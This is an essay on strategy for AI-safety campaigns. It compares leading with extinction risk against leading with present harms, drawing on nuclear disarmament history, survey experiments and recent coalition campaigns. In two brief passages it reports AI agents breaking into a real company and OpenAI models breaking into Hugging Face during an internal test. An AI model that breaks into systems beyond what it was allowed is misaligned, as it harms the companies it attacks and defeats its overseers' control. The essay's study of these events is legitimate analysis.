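Wittner's case is good on diplomacy, fairly good on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, and weaker on reducing arsenals. Arsenals grew for more than 20 years after the treaty and began to shrink only after another mass movement and a change of Soviet leader. The first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, limited launchers but allowed each missile to carry more warheads. So the treaty could have made governments more willing to negotiate while making the public less likely to demand that they disarm.

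### Two ways to keep strontium out of milk

Fallout looked like an ideal grievance for people who feared nuclear war, because the tests that contaminated milk also helped engineers develop new warheads. Ending all tests would have dealt with the contamination and slowed the arms race, but moving them underground dealt only with the contamination.

The two harms shared a cause, like soot and carbon dioxide from a chimney, but governments could remove one without the other. The result therefore depends on whether the easiest remedy that victims would accept also reduces the danger campaigners fear most. For fallout, that remedy was to test underground, as the United States already did in 57 of its 96 tests in 1962.

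Opposing the partial treaty would have been hard to defend, because children would have kept drinking contaminated milk while campaigners waited for an agreement that might never come. A campaign against other people's suffering can hardly object to a measure that relieves it. Campaigners could still ask for more, and Women Strike for Peace kept lobbying for a complete ban, but parents who had joined because of the milk had less reason to stay. Countries adopted a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not come into force.

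A present harm also helped to revive the movement. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, contamination from nuclear power plants renewed people's fears in the late 1970s, after the Vietnam War had ended and as relations between the superpowers worsened again.

### The Freeze

The largest campaign of the next wave led with nuclear war itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, wrote a short appeal for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her appeal became the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign. On 12 June 1982 about 750,000 people marched in New York. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that polls found up to 80% of the public in favour of a freeze. Voters approved it in most of the states that put it on the ballot in 1982.

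A distant catastrophe can therefore draw a huge crowd even when campaigners don't lead with a more familiar harm. But nuclear war was a less abstract danger than extinction by AI. The weapons existed, the United States had already used two of them, and officials were talking loosely about fighting a nuclear war. Campaigners also had someone to blame. Waging Nonviolence (2017) describes peace groups attacking President Reagan as the "Mad Bomber".

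The Freeze had some effect in Congress, which held up money for Reagan's new MX missile in December 1982. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote on such an important weapons programme before. The vote only delayed the missile, though, and the United States never adopted a freeze. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, but historians disagree about how much credit belongs to protesters and how much to Reagan or the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. David Meyer, a scholar of protest movements, describes the results of antinuclear campaigns as "modest wins" that took extraordinary effort.

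The Freeze also faded in the mid-1980s, after Reagan offered new arms talks and a missile shield. Leading with the main danger therefore did not protect the campaign from partial remedies, but it did mean that any remedy had to be about nuclear weapons. Governments couldn't respond just by removing fallout from milk.

### The survivors of Hiroshima

Supporters of the Freeze could introduce people to victims of a past war while trying to prevent a future one. *Dramaturgy and Social Movements* (Benford and Hunt, 1992) includes one of the researchers' accounts of a peace camp near Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. In 1985, about 175 people gathered there to hear two survivors of the atomic bombings describe the day of the attack and how other people had shunned them afterwards. An American airman who had flown over Hiroshima to film the damage spoke next. He broke down,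 embraced the survivors and asked what "we" had done to them, and nearly everyone was weeping.

The scene aroused grief and then joy at the reconciliation, but little anger. Benford and Hunt think it gave the audience a sense of duty and showed them that even opponents could change sides, two of the motives Benford had found in the movement. The audience had already come to a peace camp, so the event is better evidence of how survivors sustain activists than of how they recruit new ones. Campaigners against AI catastrophe have no equivalent survivors.

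Television also showed imaginary victims. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Reagan had seen it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". New American missiles still arrived in West Germany that week.

### Quarrels in Austin

Benford studied disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and found that they argued about how to explain the arms race as well as how to stop it. He called these arguments frame disputes and divided them into disagreements about the problem, the remedy, and how best to present both.

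The groups also argued about their allies. Members of the Revolutionary Communist Party wanted to join a peace march to Pantex and bring pictures of guns and clenched fists. Organisers feared this would damage the respectable image they had spent two years building, but excluding the party members would have contradicted the movement's belief in free speech. The coalition let them march and kept its distance from them.

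Adding another cause could lose a campaign votes. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on framing, describes a California ballot measure that originally called for a freeze and for spending money from nuclear programmes on "human needs". When polls suggested it would lose, its organisers removed the spending demand, and the measure passed. Voters may have changed their minds for other reasons, but the organisers evidently thought the second demand was reducing support.

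Campaigns also suffered when they left out other people's grievances. The Austin coalition held a barbecue in a poor neighbourhood to recruit people from minorities. A middle-aged Black man asked for some chicken to take home to his family, and an activist told him about the campaign against new missiles in Europe. He replied that nuclear war was "about the best thing that could happen to us", because it would finally put Black people on an equal footing with white people.

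## Can campaigns over present AI harms and over catastrophe help each other?

Some researchers who study the damage AI does today say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from people who already need help, and that AI companies benefit.

In experiments, people who read about extinction don't seem to care less about present AI harms, although newspapers, funders and parliaments may be less able than individuals to attend to both. Campaigners from both sides have also opposed the same federal proposal, which was defeated. But there is hardly any evidence that people who join a campaign over one harm go on to care about the other.

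### The charge of distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she wrote with Bender on the dangers of language models.

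These critics argue that concern about a hypothetical catastrophe takes attention away from people AI already harms, such as a man whom police arrest because a facial-recognition program misidentifies him. They also argue that a company gains when people call its product dangerous enough to end the world, because the product then sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched his own AI company the same year.

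*Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of Nature soon joined in, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a similar warning from Britain's House of Lords and applies it to poorer countries. One of its authors had argued elsewhere that wealthy people in the global North who warn of extinction attract more investment into the digital economy while "remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

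It is hard to test whether the warnings make the companies look good. They may well have done so in 2023. Since then, the nonprofits suing for a halt have quoted company leaders' warnings against them, so a warning that advertises a product can also help people who want to stop it.

### What extinction headlines did to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American.

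Three groups of participants each saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

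The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing. The adjusted P-value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran, and a value below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

| What people rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
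|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood within ten years | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact if they happen | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those is significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in the expected impact of present harms, narrowly missed significance. It is the study's best evidence for distraction, but it did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. Given these results, a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely.

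Even people who had just read about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones.

Some people concerned about extinction consider it settled that discussing long-term risks does not distract from present harms. According to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

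The design of the experiments supports her caution. Participants rated the dangers separately, so they could give both the highest score, and they never had to choose which one to read about, pay to address or regulate. They also saw the headlines only once, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms. It does not extend that conclusion to institutions, since newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms less visible.

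Whether campaigns over AI catastrophe divert money from work on present harms depends on what funders would otherwise have done. A foundation whose founders want to prevent human extinction might otherwise have spent the same grant on pandemics, and then researchers studying biased hiring software would have lost nothing. If a general-purpose foundation moved a grant from AI bias to extinction risk, that would be a clear case of distraction.

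California offers some evidence that a legislature can act on both harms to children and catastrophic risk in the same year. In its 2025 session it passed the first American state law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, and the first American law aimed directly at developers of the most advanced models. The second law requires companies to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But many of the companies are based in California, and its legislature may give AI more attention than most do.

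### Do recruits come to care about the other harm?

Many campaigners hope that people who join because of a present harm will stay to campaign about catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. His teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and his daughter is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. Any of them might come to a meeting about their own problem and hear about the risk of extinction from AI.

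John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a group called GuardRail Now, worries mainly about extinction but wants campaigners to take up present harms too, which he calls "side roads". Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First, calls the issues of jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms". He thinks the underlying problem is a set of unaccountable investors and executives, and that people who fear extinction are looking at the same problem from another angle.

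The gradual route, in which concern about present harms leads to concern about catastrophe, has some logic. A mother who has learned that a company ignored warnings about its chatbot may find it easier to believe that the company would ignore warnings about a more dangerous system. Surveys also suggest that concern can spread from one AI danger to another. In the British message trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. But a survey answer given minutes later doesn't show what a volunteer will believe after six months. Hoes and Gilardi don't settle the question either, because they tested whether warnings about extinction reduce concern about present harms, not whether concern about present harms increases concern about extinction.

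The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Amy Kremer told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children or helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves. Her group soon asked President Trump to require approval of the most powerful models before release. She may have changed her mind about the danger, or she may have adopted the demand as part of the job. Joe Allen, the Bannon associate who helped to conceive Humans First, told Transformer that he had never accepted that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought the warnings could still be the basis for a social movement.

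The evidence from earlier movements is mixed. School strikers in South Korea moved from complaining about older generations to wider concerns about inequality, but many American parents who had opposed nuclear tests because of contaminated milk seem to have lost interest once the tests moved underground.

### PauseAI and the 80,000 artists

Soon after PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025, one of the group's organisers wrote about trying a gradual approach and giving it up. The organiser had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to eventually accept the danger of extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later start to care about animals.

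In about a year at PauseAI's global organisation, the organiser found it harder than expected to recruit people for reasons other than extinction. The administrators of the 80,000-member Facebook group Artists Against Generative AI agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which attracted little attention. The organiser didn't know why these efforts had failed, but concluded that the group should put extinction first in everything it did.

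If even one artist in a thousand had responded, PauseAI would have gained 80 people, more than attended the DeepMind protest. But many members probably never saw the posts, and posts are a weak way to recruit people. PauseAI was also proposing a pause, whereas artists who object to companies copying their work may want those companies to ask for consent and pay them.

PauseAI failed to recruit people over copyright, so its experience doesn't show whether such recruits would have come to care about extinction.

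PauseAI UK has since settled on a compromise. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group presents itself as a movement about the risks of human-level and superhuman AI rather than current harms, and believes this helps it grow faster. It still talks about job losses and killer robots, which it calls important in themselves and a good "stepping stone" to discussing extinction. The DeepMind protest took a similar approach. Protesters complained about a broken promise, but the signs, speeches and comic sketch all mentioned extinction.

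### Five ingredients and a divided movement

In the Social Change Lab report *AI is on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe AI campaigners as few in number, concentrated in rich countries and divided between those who address present harms and those who put extinction first. They want more coordination, and money for local groups. They estimate that civic efforts to make AI safer receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Even if one side took all of the other's funding, it would still have very little compared with the industry.

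In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab says movements need five things to grow: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. It urges campaigners to connect Hollywood strikes and wrongful arrests with insiders' warnings about human extinction.

The list suggests what each side could offer the other. Parents, workers and neighbours have grievances that some, like Megan Garcia, can describe from experience. Catastrophe campaigners have had possible trigger events since July 2026, when AI agents broke into a real company. Some of them also have money. The Future of Life Institute can pay for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign, but PauseAI UK runs on about £100,000 a year.

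The list is easier to apply to past successes than to use as a forecast, and one of its examples gets the order of events wrong. Social Change Lab credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom a facial-recognition system had misidentified, with forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco banned its use by city agencies in May 2019, and the police didn't arrest Williams until January 2020.

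Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its many parts share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. She thought AI campaigners might find a common aim if they met regularly. PauseAI US already takes a similar approach. Felix De Simone, its organising director, said it welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions.

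In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would make the debate worse. He fears that simplistic ideas would take it over, and would rather rely on expert credibility and the public's existing support for regulation. McCoy replies that Congress will write AI laws anyway, and that whichever groups turn up will shape them.

### What have they done together?

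Campaigners over present harms and over catastrophe have cooperated in several ways since 2025.

| Campaign | Some of those involved | Main demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Child-safety groups, tech workers, teachers, artists and a bereaved mother | Let states keep regulating AI | The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1 |
| London march, February 2026 | PauseAI, Pull The Plug and artists | Slow down | About 300 marchers and national press coverage |
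| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Unions, churches, parents' groups, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute | 33 principles | Wide support on paper |
| Data-centre protests, July 2026 | Humans First and local residents | Stop local projects | Protests across the country |
| Lawsuit in San Francisco, November 2026 | Child-safety, consumer and AI safety groups | Stop new frontier models | No ruling by early December |

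The campaign to save state laws had the clearest result. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children and technology, announced that 77 organisations had asked congressional leaders to reject the plan. Encode, a youth group that had backed a California bill on catastrophic AI risks the year before, also helped lead that coalition. More than 140 organisations signed a separate letter, described in Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure*. Garcia wrote her own letter, as reported in Dupré's *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*.

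The ban would have blocked state laws on both chatbots and catastrophic risks, so its opponents didn't have to agree on which danger was worse or what those laws should require. Not needing that agreement makes it easier to defend an existing power to regulate than to win a new rule.

Campaigners can't take all the credit for the vote of 99 to 1, because state officials from both parties had also objected to losing their powers. The victory didn't last long. The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) published a letter that November opposing attempts to revive the ban in a defence bill. More than 250 organisations also objected, listing dangers from unfair rents to biological weapons in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress*. Congress left the ban out of the bill, but in December Trump set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By July 2026 more than 200 state lawmakers were opposing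 another federal proposal, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration required more agreement than this. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people arriving at a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else would be there. The Future of Life Institute had deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. At least 94% of those present approved each principle, though people who accept such an invitation are likely to agree more than most. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* include PauseAI; ControlAI, which lobbies politicians about extinction; and the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, which Garcia founded.

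### An uncomfortable march in London

The February march shows that sharing a platform can have drawbacks. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's global organisation, told the crowd that people with different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". But the organisers wanted different things. PauseAI was asking the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to support a pause in principle, while Pull The Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies. Transformer reported that one guest speaker, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

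*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is an account by a first-time protester who came because of extinction risk. The author liked walking with people who didn't want humanity to die, but felt that general complaints about big technology companies had overshadowed the message. They refused to chant "Pull the plug!" and were furious at a chant telling "techbros" to get "back in the basement". The author might attend another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group they disliked.

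A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that diluting the message had done little harm, and that people worried about other risks "know much we nerds need to learn". Another marcher had tried to start a chant about extinction, with some success. PauseAI UK said the two groups had equal numbers, while one marcher guessed from the sign-ups that Pull The Plug had brought three times as many.

After the march, participants discussed their concerns at tables. At one table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things. At another, everyone could agree only that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. The two groups held separate marches that autumn, two weeks apart. They may have preferred to work alone, or they may just have had different plans.

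### What do the parents, workers and neighbours want?

Bereaved parents want protection for other people's children. In April 2026 Garcia, Matt and Maria Raine, and Mandi Furniss asked Senate leaders to advance strict rules on children's use of chatbots. "For us, this issue is not abstract," they wrote, according to Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026).

Workers' demands are just as specific. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien wants the federal government to require a human safety driver in robotaxis, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). A musician at the London march suggested a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI.

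People who live near data centres mostly want companies to build them somewhere else or not at all. The July protests targeted 120 projects in 37 states, according to The New Republic's *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Protesters in Kenilworth shouted, "We want water, not AI!"

None of these people needs a halt to superintelligence to get what they are asking for, but an alliance can help them put pressure on lawmakers. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told Nguyen that her union had been on "parallel tracks" with the Future of Life Institute without knowing it. She thought her union could have raised child safety alone, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in.

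They may also want more than a chance to speak at events. Transformer notes that women whom strangers have humiliated with deepfakes, and workers in Nairobi who filter traumatic material for a few dollars an hour or less, have little presence in the organisations that campaign about extinction. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, doubted that a solution devised without people like him would benefit him. McCoy's reason for putting the most affected people at the centre was that they will fight the hardest.

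Some people harmed by AI won't want to work with every potential ally. Before the Kenilworth protest, progressives emailed Renee Spaziani because they feared that Humans First supported causes they opposed, such as harsh immigration enforcement. Spitfire News objected when an organiser from the group praised an AI plan by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Blackburn had strongly implied that an earlier child-safety bill was meant to keep children from becoming transgender. A transgender teenager harmed by a chatbot might reasonably feel less safe in a coalition that includes Blackburn.

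The best shared demands would help people who are already suffering even if no catastrophe comes. PauseAI UK is assembling a coalition for a British law that would make AI developers liable for harm. A bereaved family could use it to sue, and the threat of damages might make companies more careful with future models. Parents could support the law without believing that AI might cause extinction, though on its own it would be a weak defence against that risk.

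## Do borrowed grievances change what a campaign asks for and whether it is believed?

Most grievances about AI suggest narrower remedies than a liability law. Parents ask for age checks and artists for payment. A campaign that takes up their cause has to ask for the same things or explain why it won't. Most of these remedies would leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged, and a few might increase it.

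Borrowed grievances can also make a campaign less credible. Critics accuse groups that fear extinction of polling the public to find a more popular complaint and then pretending to care about it. The accusation is often unfair, because many of these groups state their main aim openly. But experiments with companies suggest that a hidden aim does real damage when people discover it.

### Five grievances and their remedies

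The people most afraid of extinction want something much more drastic than age checks. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for a law that would stop AI from becoming more capable well before it reaches superintelligence. His organisation has also drafted a treaty covering the expensive specialised chips that advanced AI needs.

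The table compares narrow remedies for five grievances with broader ones that the same people might accept.

| Grievance | Narrow remedy | Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Broader remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | Age checks, or no companion chatbots for under-18s | Unchanged | Outside testing of new models before release |
| Job losses | Income support, or public shares in AI companies | Unchanged, or higher if voters come to depend on the shares | Power to delay a system while officials assess its effects |
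| Copying of artists' work | Consent and payment | Roughly unchanged | Compulsory records of how companies train their models |
| Data centres | Local bans | Slightly lower if companies build fewer, higher if they move to places that are harder to inspect | A national register of large sites and what they run |
| AI weapons | Human approval of every attack | Lower for accidental war, otherwise unchanged | A treaty with inspections |

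The effect of the grievance about AI weapons depends on whose weapons people fear. Voters who fear a rival country's weapons may ask their own government to build better ones faster, which would probably increase the risk.

Giving the American public shares in AI companies is a popular remedy that could backfire. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a tech founder who wants campaigners to lead with present harms notes that Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed this in June 2026. People who lost their jobs would receive some of the profits. But a halt to AI development would cost public shareholders money, so millions of voters would have a new reason to oppose one. The shares could also give the public votes to slow a company down, so the effect would depend on whether people cared more about safety or dividends.

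British organisations of authors, musicians, actors, illustrators and photographers have asked the government for new rules on AI, according to The Contentious Politics of AI Network. Paying these creators would make training more expensive, but the richest companies, which build the most capable models, could most easily afford it.

### Would blocking data centres slow AI down?

The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but defends data centres, doubts that local bans on them would achieve much. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked data centres elsewhere. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no local campaign that has blocked one of these. Bans mostly restrict the computing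 that serves customers, so AI would become slower and more expensive for the public while companies kept training more capable models.

Masley also worries that voters will see a ban on data centres as the toughest position a politician can take on AI. A politician who has passed a ban can claim to have dealt with the problem, and a bill to regulate the models themselves then looks unnecessary. He admits he is unsure about this, and a legislature can pass both.

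Masley may underestimate what many local campaigns can do together. Companies cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), and analysts at Morgan Stanley called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint". If suitable sites and electricity become scarce everywhere, companies can't solve the problem by moving. Masley himself thinks that a national ban combined with strict export controls could be good policy. So the neighbours' grievance could reduce the risk, but probably only if it led to much broader restrictions than they had asked for.

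It is also unclear what the neighbours want. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* reports that 75% of Americans oppose data centres in their area, and that support is lower than for coal plants, which do more harm to people nearby. The essay concludes that most opposition isn't about physical nuisance. But Masley points to a poll by the news site Heatmap in which very few opponents, answering in their own words, gave a reason resembling fear of advanced AI. People may simply dislike the companies, in which case neither quieter cooling fans nor a safety test would satisfy them.

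### Tools that work against more than one danger

Testing, incident reports, liability and the power to halt a model are useful because a government could apply them to many dangers. The tech founder argues that rules for children's chatbots and rules for the most advanced models need many of the same measures, but calls this the least proven claim in the essay.

Measures against chatbots' harms to children overlap less with measures against catastrophe than they appear to. Testers who check whether a chatbot flirts with children won't discover whether the same model could help design a virus. Consumer laws also usually apply only after a company releases a product, whereas OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A duty to report incidents involving companion chatbots wouldn't have covered that break-in. The power to halt a model could be the most adaptable of these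 tools if a regulator can use it before release and for more than one kind of harm.

A regulator needs staff who understand AI, a legal right to examine models, and experience dealing with uncooperative companies. These take years to develop, and even a narrow law on chatbots could start that process.

So far, though, American states have dealt with catastrophic risk in separate laws rather than by gradually widening laws about children. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law aimed at the developers of the most advanced models, and Illinois added yearly outside audits in July 2026. None of the three laws requires independent testing before release.

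### Did one girl's death lead to a much wider law?

The founder's main example of a narrow grievance leading to broad regulation is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who died in 2017, aged 14, after seeing a great deal of online material about depression, self-harm and suicide. Her father later spoke publicly about what social media companies had shown her. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers far more than this kind of material, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

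The dates fit this account poorly. The government published a strategy paper on internet safety in October 2017, the month before Molly died. It promised legislation in May 2018, and her father first spoke to the national media in January 2019. According to a timeline from Britain's technology department, DSIT (2025), the white paper setting out the government's plans was published on 8 April 2019, more than three years before the inquest ended. Clean Up the Internet, a campaign group, notes that most of the issues the coroner raised had already come up while the government was developing the bill. The law was also broad because other people had campaigned about terrorism, child abuse and fraud.

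The case still mattered. The coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly's death "in a more than minimal way", according to CYP Now's *Molly Russell*. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that the coroner raised six concerns, including the lack of age checks and of separate platforms for children. Burrows's *Tackling preventable harm* describes how the family's lawyer showed MPs and peers some of the material, which was too harmful for newspapers to publish. Bereaved families also won a provision of their own, which now lets Ofcom, the regulator, demand information from technology companies on behalf of a coroner investigating a child's death (5Rights Foundation, *Online Safety Act fact sheet*, 2025).

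Public concern for children has probably protected the Act since then. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused and the government has continued to strengthen it.

In other respects the Act did less than campaigners had hoped. In *The Online Safety Act must go further*, Onwurah (2025) complains that the Act doesn't clearly deal with legal but harmful material, partly because of concerns about free speech. Before the Act passed, Open Rights Group predicted in *Molly Russell inquest and the online platforms debate* that the bill was unlikely to solve the problems the inquest had revealed.

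The example therefore supports a modest version of the founder's hope. Grieving families can help pass a law, improve it and protect it from repeal, and a regulator can later apply it to new products. But the Act spread from some online harms to others, and controlling how companies train dangerous models would be a much bigger change. The 1963 test-ban treaty also shows that governments can remove the harm people complain about while leaving the larger danger in place.

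### "Whatever messages will turn people against AI"

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a 2026 letter to his readers, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in it, objects to borrowed grievances. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He worries about organisations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He describes a large British study, apparently Social Change Lab's trial, in which messages about warfare and the environment worked better than messages about extinction. He therefore predicts many more arguments about warfare and the environment.

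Ng finds AI in warfare alarming and thinks child safety and job losses deserve serious attention, but he objects to exaggeration, which he thinks leads to bad laws. He gives the example of nuclear power, where he believes exaggerated fears held back construction and caused millions of early deaths from the air pollution of other energy sources. So when someone argues against AI, he asks whether their position is consistent or they are promoting whatever will sway the public at that moment.

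Ng's question is reasonable, but he doesn't name a group that has promoted a concern it didn't hold. He also treats very different people as one "anti-AI coalition". A nurse who has never mentioned extinction isn't being inconsistent when she campaigns about her job. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the label "anti-tech extremism", which covers people worried about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power.

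Social Change Lab was also open about its aims and funding. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, posted on Manifund, it asked for $52,750 to find the messages that get people to act, and offered to advise at least two advocacy groups on the results. It listed its recent funders, which included climate and anti-poverty charities. The lab studies several kinds of protest movement, so it had good reason to compare harms without preferring one.

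Ng's objection does identify a gap in the plan. The lab's stated objectives included finding out which concerns mobilise people, but not whether acting on those concerns would make AI less dangerous. A campaign that followed the results without checking this could win more support for demands that would not reduce the danger.

### The charge of bait-and-switch

In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses a documentary of scrutinising extinction campaigners too little. She has criticised message testing since 2023. Ben's Bites' *AI panic campaigns are targeting to influence public policy* summarises her early articles about surveys by Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory. The surveys found that "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

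Those groups were testing different words for the danger they said they feared, which is ordinary campaigning, and they weren't hiding their aims. *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, for example, celebrated the British prime minister's interest in existential risk and called on supporters to "go all the way to a moratorium".

Weiss-Blatt's argument about effective altruism is stronger. In a 2024 article she claimed that the movement had attracted people through global poverty while its leaders cared most about AI. She quoted Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that the movement's other causes mattered mainly because they eventually drew more people into "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". A member who had helped build the movement later said he felt that a careers adviser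 had a hidden agenda to push him into AI.

These quotations show that some influential people deliberately led with a more popular cause, but they don't support her conclusion that the whole movement was a trick. Its donors did pay for malaria nets, and many members say they changed their minds after hearing the arguments about AI. She also quotes a 2019 recruitment guide that warned against "bait and switch" and advised members to mention a wide range of causes from the start.

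The accusation fits today's extinction campaigners less well. Yudkowsky has since put his fear of extinction in the title of a book. His co-author, Nate Soares, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that too many colleagues are still cowardly about it. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required (roughly) yearly safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it, though nobody can know whether blunter language would have saved it.

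### What happens when people discover a hidden aim?

The closest research is on campaign groups that some corporations fund under names that conceal who is behind them. In an experiment reported in 2007, Michael Pfau and colleagues found that these groups' campaigns moved opinion in the company's favour as long as nobody exposed them, but turned people against the company once they learned that it had deliberately misled them.

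Admitting an interest may prevent some of this damage. In experiments published in 2003, Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier found that people became sceptical when a company that obviously stood to gain claimed to be acting purely for the public good. They were less sceptical when it also acknowledged the benefit to itself. An AI campaign could similarly say, "We started because we fear extinction, and we also want chatbots to be safe for children."

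People may forgive someone for hiding a fear more readily than for hiding a profit motive, so these findings might exaggerate the danger for campaigners. Disclosing a message's source also doesn't always weaken the message. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read policy arguments, some labeled as written by AI or by a human expert. But readers can't learn what an author wants from a label about authorship.

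Some advocacy already joins causes openly. The script that did best in the Engagious focus groups moved from present problems to catastrophe in one sitting, so listeners did not discover the argument about catastrophe later. The Future of Life Institute is similarly open about its allies in the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

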